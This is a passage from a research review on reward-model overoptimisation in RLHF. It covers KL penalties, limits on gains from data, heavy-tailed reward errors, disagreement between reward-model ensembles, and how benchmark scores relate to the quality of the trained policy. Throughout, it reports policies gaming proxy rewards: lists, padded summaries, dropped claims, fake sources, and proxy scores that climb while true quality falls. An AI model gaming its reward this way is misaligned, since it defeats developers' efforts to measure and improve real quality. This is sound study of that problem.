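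*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) seems to find the opposite. With an ordinary reward model, PPO produced a much better policy with a KL penalty than without one. But the comparison was between finished policies, and the one trained without a penalty had moved much further from the initial model. Both results make sense if the penalty works like early stopping. With a reward model built to underrate unfamiliar responses, the policy did better without the penalty.

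If the KL penalty is too strong, the policy gains little from a good reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories with online DPO, in which a judge model repeatedly compares new pairs of the policy's own responses. A larger, 32-billion-parameter judge gave the gold ratings, on the Elo scale used in chess. Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best gold rating from 357 to 1,122. By their rough estimates, the KL divergence at those two peaks was about 0.06 and 0.9 nats, so even the policy with the weakest penalty may not have moved far enough to overoptimise.

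Methods that skip the reward model overoptimise too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. As the KL divergence grew, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-written ones rose and then fell. Runs with a weak penalty often peaked after a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, to about the same degree. The smallest models overoptimised almost at once, while the largest hardly did when trained with IPO. Rafailov and colleagues blame the loss function, which many different policies can minimise, including some that mostly give responses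 that don't appear in the preference data.

### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no clear scaling law for the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues propose a law in which the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and the policy is at most $K$ nats from the reference policy.

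Their model treats the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The average gain Δ then satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The limit from $K$ holds even for someone who knows every reward. For any positive number $t$, a general inequality about KL divergence gives

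$$t\,\Delta \;\le\; K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{t(R-\mu)}\big] \;=\; K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

where $R$ is the gold reward of a response from the reference policy. With $t = 1/\beta$, this is the familiar fact that no policy can beat the closed-form optimum of the KL-regularised objective. Dividing by $t$ and choosing the best value, $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. A policy 2 nats from the reference policy can therefore gain at most two standard deviations.

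$M$ limits the gain because the comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the best of the $2pM$ relevant responses, and the largest of $N$ independent normal draws exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ on average. The extra 1 in the formula allows for choosing a response that nobody compared.

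Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a factor of √2 of the upper bound when $K$ and $M$ are very large. At realistic sizes the gap is wider, about a factor of two for 300,000 comparisons and $p$ = 1%.

Here is what each tenfold increase in data buys if $p$ is 1%:

| Comparisons | Useful KL divergence (nats) | Largest gain (in units of σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 6.4 | 3.58 |
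| 300,000 | 8.7 | 4.17 |
| 3,000,000 | 11.0 | 4.69 |

Going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons raises the limit by only 12%. Doubling it would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ comparisons.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, formed 300 pairs per prompt, and trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached for any n. The curve $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in that peak, and about 95% to 96% when they added noise that flipped a third of the labels. Reweighting the same responses by the exponential of their scores, to imitate KL-regularised training, gave almost the same fits.

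These fits show that returns to data diminish sharply. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a straight line in $M$ explained only 57% of the variation and a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80%, compared with 99.2% for $\sqrt{\log M}$. The fits are weaker evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$, which explained 99.0% for the same proxy. That difference was not significant, but it was for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

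The fits also don't confirm the mechanism. In the theory, data help only by revealing the rewards of the responses compared. In the experiment, the test prompts were new and their responses had appeared in no comparison, so all the gain came from the reward models' generalisation. Aouad and colleagues use $p$ as a stand-in for generalisation across prompts, but they don't measure it.

In practice, $K$ should grow like log $M$, so for best-of-n, ten times as much data justifies drawing ten times as many responses. This rule is an inference from the theorem. The experiment fitted the height of the peak but not its location, and it didn't involve training any policies. Because $p$ is unknown, developers can use the rule to decide how much to raise an existing KL limit, but not where to set the first one.

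The theorem doesn't predict the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured, either. Its proxy gives each response the average gold reward that the data imply, so optimising past the limit adds KL divergence with no benefit but doesn't lower gold reward. Real reward models overrate some responses, so optimising against them past the limit can lower gold reward.

### When the rarest errors are enormous

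A limit on KL divergence works only if extreme errors are rare enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study reward models whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. They prove that some policies then achieve arbitrarily high average proxy reward at arbitrarily small KL divergence, with no real gain in gold reward.

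In the proof, the policy moves a little probability to a few responses with very large errors. Suppose that, for every $t$ above 1, one in $t^3$ of the reference policy's responses has an error above $t$. One response in a billion then has an error above 1,000. Raising the total probability of those responses to 1% adds about 15 points to the average proxy reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference policy. Raising the total probability of responses with errors above a million to one in 100,000 instead adds the same 15 points with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

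With lighter tails, choosing rarer responses no longer reduces the KL divergence needed for a given gain. If one response in $e^t$ had an error above $t$, for example, each of those two changes would require about 10 nats and add about 10 points.

In the heavy-tailed case, the gold reward hardly changes because nearly all of the policy's responses stay the same. The KL-regularised objective allows such policies, and because their scores have no upper limit, it has no best policy. Training might still never reach them, because the policy would rarely produce the one-in-a-billion responses that training would have to reinforce.

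Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for token sequences that Starling would overrate raised its score from a typical 0.33 to only 2.24. The chat model was so unlikely to write the sequence this search found that making it do so 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points.

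This evidence is reassuring but limited. It covers two small reward models, and no search can cover the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The score tails that Kwa and colleagues measured suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. A reward model with a limited input length can't have heavy tails, because it has a largest possible score. In practice, though, it matters whether that score is large enough to outweigh the penalty for KL divergence.

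*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on large probability ratios. One version of Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient. In the example above, it would be about 11.5 nats for the first change and 18.4 for the second, so the penalty would grow as responses get rarer instead of shrinking. The paper proves that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the proxy reward for a broad class of heavy tails, though that class excludes power laws like the one in this example.

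Light-tailed errors don't prevent ordinary overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the gold reward without limit. Gao and colleagues, however, saw the gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that errors and gold reward are not independent, but they accept that Gao and colleagues' reward models may have had heavier tails.

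An example adapted from theirs shows how stricter selection can lower the average gold reward when the reward model's error depends on the gold reward. Gold rewards are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores responses exactly right unless their gold reward is between −1 and 1, in which case it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. About 14% of all responses score above 2, and their average gold reward is 0.57. About 2% score above 4, and their average is 0.32. The average falls because nearly all of the highest scores belong to mediocre responses with large positive noise.

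### Two similar reward models under growing pressure

None of these experiments compared, at each KL divergence, policies trained on two nearly identical reward models. Any claim about how such policies would compare is therefore partly an inference from the curves and the theorems.

When optimisation is very light, the choice of reward model can't matter much. The argument behind $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ also bounds the gold reward a policy can lose, so two policies within $K$ nats of the reference policy differ in gold reward by at most $2\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. At 0.01 nats that is 0.28 standard deviations, even if one of the reward models is useless. At 1 nat the bound is 2.8 standard deviations, so beyond that a small difference in gold reward has to come from the reward models being similar.

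Gao and colleagues' measurements suggest how the gap then grows. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same $a$ for reward models of every size, so the curves differed only in $b$. If two reward models both have $a = 1$, but one has $b = 0.4$ and the other $b = 0.5$, the formula gives these gains in gold score:

| KL divergence (nats) | b = 0.4 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
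| 4 | 1.45 | 1.31 |
| 16 | 1.78 | 1.23 |
| 36 | 1.70 | 0.62 |

The coefficients are again only illustrative, but the pattern holds for any pair of reward models with the same $a$. The two reward models look equally good at 1 nat, and the gap between them widens with further optimisation. One policy is still improving at 16 nats, while the other peaked at about 7 nats.

Similarly, when $p$ = 1%, the data limit puts the same upper bound on the gains of reward models trained on 30,000 and on 300,000 comparisons until the policy is 6.4 nats away. The extra data can raise this bound only beyond that distance. At shorter distances, the reward model trained on more data may still do better, because real reward models needn't reach the bound.

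Gao and colleagues tested whether reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons perform equally well under optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of training data. They found what they call weak evidence for this at n = 1,000. The test stopped at about 6 nats, and all the proxies learned from the same gold model.

Raychev and colleagues measured a case in which the more accurate of two reward models at first produced the better policy, but produced the worse one after further training. Both reward models were judges with 4 billion parameters that reasoned before giving a verdict. One had been trained on the gold model's labels and agreed with them on 83% of held-out pairs, while the other was the original model, which agreed on 60%. The policy trained with the more accurate judge reached a gold rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with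 the weaker judge was at 542.

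## Do reward models trained on the same data lead to the same responses?

Reward models trained on the same data usually don't lead to the same responses. Even when their accuracy on held-out comparisons is almost the same, they often favour different responses. Many of these responses are about equally good. Others reflect mistakes particular to one reward model, and developers can reduce such mistakes by averaging the scores of several reward models. But some mistakes are common to all the reward models, and language models trained on any of them tend to have the same faults.

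### Twenty-five reward models from one dataset

A training procedure is underspecified if it reliably produces models that do well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently from one another on other data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether reward model training is underspecified in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained the language model T5 five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each of the five models on the same data with five more seeds, which gave 25 reward models. They did this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in conversation, and writing summaries that are faithful to an article.

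The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, they ranked 71.4% of summary comparisons correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. For conversation, the average was 69.2% and the standard deviation 0.6 points.

Eisenstein and colleagues then used best-of-n to see how often two of the models would pick the same response from the same n candidates. These are the results for Reddit summaries at the largest size:

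| Responses drawn (n) | Same pick, same pretraining seed | Same pick, different pretraining seeds | Same pick by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 4 | 74% | 62% | 25% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

Two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 summaries 60% of the time, and on the best reply in conversation 56% of the time. Larger models didn't agree more often on summaries. The 220-million-parameter models picked the same summary 45% of the time, compared with 40% for the largest models.

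### Different picks and worse picks

Two reward models can pick different responses because they score several of them almost equally, as in the earlier example of the two Ramaphosa answers. To see how much the disagreement matters, Eisenstein and colleagues also scored each model's picks with the other models. A 3-billion-parameter model scored its best-of-64 summary 2.21 points higher than an average summary. Models from other pretraining runs scored the same summary 1.68 points higher than average, 76% of that gain. So the other models usually rated the pick highly even when they would have picked something else.

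The share was also 76% at n = 2 and n = 16, whereas overoptimisation would have made it fall as n grew. It did fall for the smallest models, but only from 83% to 80%.

But the other reward models learned from the same data, so they may overrate the same responses. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used a larger and more accurate T5 reward model as a judge. When a single 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, the judge rated its pick above the reference policy's summary 85.3% of the time on average. This rose to 90.0% when the researchers picked summaries by the average score of five models with different pretraining seeds. Averaging wouldn't have helped if the models had differed only over equally good summaries, so some of a single model's picks must have been mistakes, at least by this judge's standard.

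This experiment is strong evidence that similar reward models lead to different responses. It is weaker evidence about whether the resulting policies vary in quality, because an average win rate for single models doesn't show how much the best and worst of them differ.

The reward models also disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on. Every 2,000 steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post from the policy and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, especially when β was small and when the two reward models had different pretraining seeds. Part of the fall may be harmless, because if training makes a policy's five summaries more alike, tiny differences in score can change their order.

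### Where the differences come from

Reward models that start from the same pretrained model but are trained on different comparisons also disagree. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split Anthropic's comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They trained policies on one reward model and scored the policies' responses with both. The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models, of up to 52 billion parameters, were more robust than smaller ones.

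This split-data test needs no new human labels, but Bai and colleagues warn that the two reward models may fail in the same ways. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the two models share pretraining data, so the gap between them may understate the problem.

The result also depends on the dataset. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) repeated the test with best-of-n. On Anthropic's comparisons, the two reward models' scores diverged only slightly, and only at larger values of n. On SHP, a dataset of preferences inferred from Reddit votes, they diverged clearly from about n = 4.

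Reward models can also differ when they are trained on the same comparisons and start from the same pretrained model. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models from one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 50,000 comparisons. The ten models' scores for the same response typically had a standard deviation of about 2 points. The gap between the scores of a preferred and a rejected response also varied a lot between models, so they differed by more than a harmless constant.

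A spread of 2 points is large for Bradley–Terry scores, but the ten models were ten output layers on one shared network. Banerjee and colleagues trained the whole network with a single output layer, then froze the rest, added nine more output layers and trained only those ten. At the learning rate they used, the 2,060 training steps could move each weight by only about 0.02. Some of the spread may therefore be left over from the layers' random starting values, and ten separately trained reward models might differ by more or by less.

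Training repeatedly on the same reward signal can produce policies of different quality. Banerjee and colleagues trained the small language model GPT-2 80 times with PPO, each time on the average of the ten scores. They then evaluated the policies with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model, and 29% did no better than the original GPT-2. When they penalised changes more heavily for responses on which the ten scores disagreed, that share fell to 5%, and the average quality was about the same. With this much variation between runs, training one policy on each of two reward models wouldn't show which reward model was better.

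More recent studies have used newer models but cover only parts of the chain from training data to responses. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 on identical comparisons with identical settings. They then used each reward model to score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and freedom higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about love and friendship lower.

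With 77,000 comparisons, this difference narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the Llama-based and Gemma-based models close together, and a gap still remained between each of them and the Qwen-based models. Christian and colleagues didn't train any policies, but if one policy answered "Freedom" and another "Love", the two answers would be dissimilar but might be equally good.

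Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that reward models slightly favour text written by the language model they were built from, whatever comparisons they were trained on.

Changing only the seed has a smaller effect on overall accuracy. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), reward models trained with five different seeds varied by only about 0.011 in overall score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, but by 0.072 on its questions with several equally correct answers. Reward models with similar overall scores can therefore still differ in ways that matter for particular kinds of question.

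### What averaging can fix

Developers often combine several reward models into an ensemble and train on their average score. How much this helps depends on how correlated the models' errors are. Suppose there are $J$ models whose errors each have variance σ², and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use the standard formula for the variance of the average error:

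$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging five reward models with uncorrelated errors reduces the error variance to a fifth of a single model's. If the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and adding more models can't bring it below half.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a corresponding result for policies. As developers average more reward models, the optimal policy's gold reward approaches what it would be if they trained on the gold reward itself. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of reward models, so halving it takes four times as many models. The proof assumes that the reward models are independent draws and that their errors average to zero on every response. If all the models overrate long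 answers, the average will too, however many models it includes.

Reward models that start from the same pretrained network tend to have correlated errors. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, fine-tuned several reward models from one language model and tested whether their disagreement indicated where they were wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too alike and suggested pretraining several language models separately, as Eisenstein and colleagues later did.

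The results mostly supported this suggestion. On best-of-64 summaries, the win rate was 85.3% for a single model, 87.3% for an average of five models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, and 90.0% for an average of five with different pretraining seeds. On best-of-32 conversation replies, the corresponding win rates were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%.

For reinforcement learning, the benefit depended on β. These are the larger T5 judge's average scores for conversation policies trained with the smallest reward models:

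| KL coefficient (β) | One reward model | Average of five fine-tuning seeds | Average of five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The choice of reward model matters a great deal at β = 0.025 but hardly at all at β = 0.3. Even averaging over pretraining seeds did not prevent overoptimisation at this size, since lowering β from 0.05 to 0.025 reduced the score from 1.75 to 1.22.

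Averaging helped less with larger reward models. With 3 billion parameters and β = 0.025, the three scores were 2.32, 2.48 and 2.55. Averaging over pretraining seeds also wasn't always better than averaging over fine-tuning seeds. For summarisation policies trained with the largest reward models at β = 0.01, both kinds of average scored about 2.4, compared with 1.7 for a single model. Averaging over fine-tuning seeds gives some of the benefit with much less compute, because it doesn't require pretraining five language models.

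The T5 judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with PaLM 2, a Google language model that wasn't trained on those comparisons. PaLM 2 also rated the results of averaging reward models above those of using a single one. But its ratings showed more overoptimisation, with win rates falling as policies moved further from the reference policy. The T5 judge had probably missed some of the reward models' errors because it made the same ones.

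### Errors that all the models share

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing the trained policies' responses with the human comparisons. In the conversation data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning with three of the five individual reward models, or with the average of all five, about half of the policy's responses were lists.

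When the policy trained on the average reward, its summaries of Reddit posts became about twice as long, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, but training exaggerated both preferences far beyond anything in the data. When the policy was rewarded for faithfulness to an article, its summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers. A summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to contradict the article, so the policy can easily score well this way without writing more useful summaries.

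Eisenstein and colleagues think training moves the policy towards responses unlike those in the data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Other shared errors come from the people who made the comparisons. Bai and colleagues did not expect their workers to check facts, and found that the workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. A reward model that learns this preference will give higher scores to responses with invented sources, whatever its random seed.

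Similar reward models can therefore produce language models that word their answers differently but have the same faults. Two companies that train reward models on the same public dataset might both produce long-winded assistants that overuse lists. If each company checked its assistant with the other's reward model, both assistants would probably score well.

Afrin and Shihab prove that reward models' scores alone can't reveal an error the models all share. Suppose every reward model in an ensemble gives lists half a point too much. The scores are the same as they would be if lists really were half a point better, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two cases. Finding such an error requires outside evidence, such as an answer key or a careful human check.

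Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The true number of equivalent independent models may be higher, because they measured errors against another reward model, and any mistakes in that model look like errors that all four share. In a separate test on grade-school mathematics, where they could check the answers, averaging five reward models raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points over single models.

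Combining models from different developers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward came from four language models of different families, including the policy itself. Each judged the policy's solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and the reward was the average log-probability they assigned to the answer "Yes". The policy's accuracy rose at first but fell with longer training. The average reward kept rising, so the fall could be detected only by checking the solutions against known answers.

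## Do reward models with similar benchmark scores train equally good language models?

Reward models with similar benchmark scores often train equally good language models, but some with nearly equal scores have trained language models of very different quality. A very low score reliably predicts a poor language model. Above that level, the score predicts the results of best-of-n fairly well but those of reinforcement learning badly. Some reward models with very different scores have also trained almost equally good language models.

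The score is usually a ranking accuracy. RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark, consists of pairs of responses, so a reward model that guesses gets 50%. Most of the 1,865 prompts in its successor, RewardBench 2, come with four responses, only one of which is right, so guessing gets 25%. About 70% of the prompts are real user requests that no earlier benchmark had included. Many other benchmarks reuse prompts from the tests that developers later give to the language model, which can make the two sets of results agree more than they should.

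### Where the score made little difference

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmark tasks. A version trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3.

Nine of the reward models matched the policy closely. Malik and colleagues built them from the policy's own starting model or a later version of it, and their training data included the kind of prompts used in PPO. The other eight were either deliberately bad or mismatched in some way:

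| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Matched, but with flipped training labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |
| Built from a different model | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |
| Trained only on different prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |

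The best-of-16 results come from a different set of tasks, so they aren't comparable with the PPO results.

The nine matched reward models differed by up to 19 points on the benchmark, but their policies finished within 1.2 points of one another and about level with the DPO model. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score, 55.6. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result was −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with only nine models. Two of the nine had the same base model, data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, but their policies still finished 0.8 points apart, so much of the 1.2-point spread may be noise.

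The correlation across all 17 reward models is 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 without the reward model that scored 6.1, whose policy ended 16 points below where it started. The benchmark was therefore useful for identifying a broken reward model but not for ranking the others.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) had found something similar with an older 13-billion-parameter policy. They trained reward models of two sizes, each on either UltraFeedback alone or a mixture of preference datasets. The policy averaged 56.8 on eleven benchmarks before it was trained with these reward models.

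| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-n average | Grade-school maths after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average of all eleven after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average, but the four averages are so close that their order may not mean much.

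Policies with similar averages also differed widely on individual tasks. The two 70-billion-parameter reward models scored within 0.3 points of each other on RewardBench, and the policies trained with them had averages a point apart. But one policy was 6.5 points better at mathematics, and the other was 4.9 points better at open-ended requests.

Averaging over many benchmarks also makes policies look more alike because some benchmarks barely respond to this kind of training. When Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on 14 preference datasets, its score for factual knowledge stayed within about a point. The overall average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, so the choice of preference data mattered much more than the choice among these four reward models.

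### Equal scores, unequal language models

Malik and colleagues also found clear counterexamples. A matched reward model that scored 68.7 on the benchmark produced a policy that scored 59.8. A reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored slightly higher on the benchmark, at 69.4, but its policy scored only 56.4.

That Llama-based reward model allows a fairly clean comparison, because Malik and colleagues trained it on the same preference data, at the same learning rate and for the same single pass as two reward models built from the policy's own starting model. Switching to the Llama base model raised the benchmark score by about 10 points but lowered the PPO result by 3 to 4 points. The other two Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores of all 17 but did even worse in PPO. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with β lowered from 0.05 to 0.0325, and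 the shortfall remained.

They conclude that a reward model should share the policy's lineage. The two lineages here, Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct, descend from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training. If such a small difference always did this much harm, most reward models that developers download would be poor choices for PPO.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a larger project at Nvidia, suggests that the rule isn't general. The team trained a policy descended from Qwen3-8B-Base using a reward model built from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a separately pretrained model from an earlier generation. The policy's score on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 70 to 91. However, the reward model was about nine times as large as the policy, and the training prompts came from the reward model's own preference data. Either might compensate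 for a difference in lineage.

The prompts in a reward model's training data also seem to matter. Malik and colleagues built two reward models from the policy's own starting model but trained them only on a dataset called Skywork, whose prompts differ from the ones in PPO. Their policies scored 57.0 and 58.5. The policy scored 60.4 with a reward model that had the same settings as the better of the two but was also trained on data with matching prompts. The gap of 1.9 points is larger than the 0.8 points between two runs with the same recipe, but not by much. Wang and colleagues saw a larger effect when they trained on prompts unfamiliar to the reward model. Their runs often became unstable, and some collapsed.

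Wen and colleagues studied the link between accuracy and policy quality more systematically. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each, and then trained a policy on each reward model. They used each reward model in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gain in gold reward from training on the proxy by the gain from training on the gold model. For example, if training on the gold model added 2 points and training on the proxy added 1.5, the result would be 0.75.

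The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. But proxies with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality, and the most accurate proxy often didn't produce the best one. The average of one divided by its policy's rank was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, where 1 would mean its policy always ranked first.

The earlier model, in which the proxy score is the gold score plus independent normal noise, shows why this spread is informative. In that model, ranking accuracy $a$ determines the share $d$ of any increase in proxy score that is real:

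$$d = \sin^2\!\big(\pi\,(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

Wen and colleagues solved this relationship numerically, but the closed form follows from a standard result about pairs of normal variables. At 75% accuracy, half of any increase in the reward model's score is real, and at 90% about nine-tenths is. If all reward models erred in this way, two with equal accuracy would give the same expected gold reward in best-of-n for every n. Wen and colleagues found clear departures from the predicted curve, so equally accurate reward models must make different kinds of errors.

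Some of the spread may come from the gold models rather than the proxies. The gold score hardly fell as n increased when the gold model was the reward model trained on unflipped labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies when the gold model was one trained with 15% of its labels flipped. A model trained on that many wrong labels is a questionable standard of quality. The 90 pairs also aren't independent, because they all come from the same ten reward models.

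### Two judges and one collapse

One counterexample involves generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before choosing the better of two responses. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks. It used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with PPO. For every prompt, the reward model compared the policy's response with a fixed response from another model, and the policy received +1 if the reward model chose its response and −1 otherwise. Responses much longer than the fixed one automatically received −1.

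On tests of science, coding, instruction following and general conversation, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The reward didn't show this difference, because it rose steadily in both runs.

Lai and colleagues looked for an explanation in the judges' reasoning. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and gives advice in a bulleted list, while the other is clinical and tells the user to practise more. A judge correctly picks the sympathetic response, but its stated reason is that the list is easier to scan. An accuracy benchmark counts this choice as correct, but a policy trained with this judge might learn to write lists instead of being sympathetic.

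To measure how often this happens, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for every comparison, drawing on human comments where these existed. It then checked whether each judge's reasoning identified the same decisive factor. The last two columns show the share of a judge's correct verdicts that failed this check:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Wrong reasons, RRM-32B | Wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B |
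|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Lai and colleagues split RewardBench 2 into pairs and left out the questions with several right answers, so these figures are much higher than those of Malik and colleagues.

The measure has some weaknesses. A response can be better for several reasons, and a judge fails even if it gives a valid reason that the reference explanation leaves out. When Lai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro as a judge, it also marked its own reasoning, and it had the lowest failure rate of any model, between 1.6% and 5.6%. The check agreed well with human annotators, with an F1 score of 0.90, but this comparison covered only 53 cases. A judge's written explanation may also not reflect what determined its verdict.

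Lai and colleagues write that high rates of wrong reasons directly drive the policy's decline. This is plausible, but their comparison can't establish it, because the two judges differ in size and training as well as in the quality of their reasoning. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same model family as the policy, which may have contributed to the result.

### Small differences near the top of the scale

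Scores can also look more similar than they are. Wang and colleagues trained reward models of four sizes on the same preference data. Their RewardBench scores rose with size, from 92.0 for the 7-billion-parameter model to 93.2, 93.6 and finally 95.2 for the 72-billion-parameter model. The largest model scored only 3.2 points higher than the smallest but made about 40% fewer errors.

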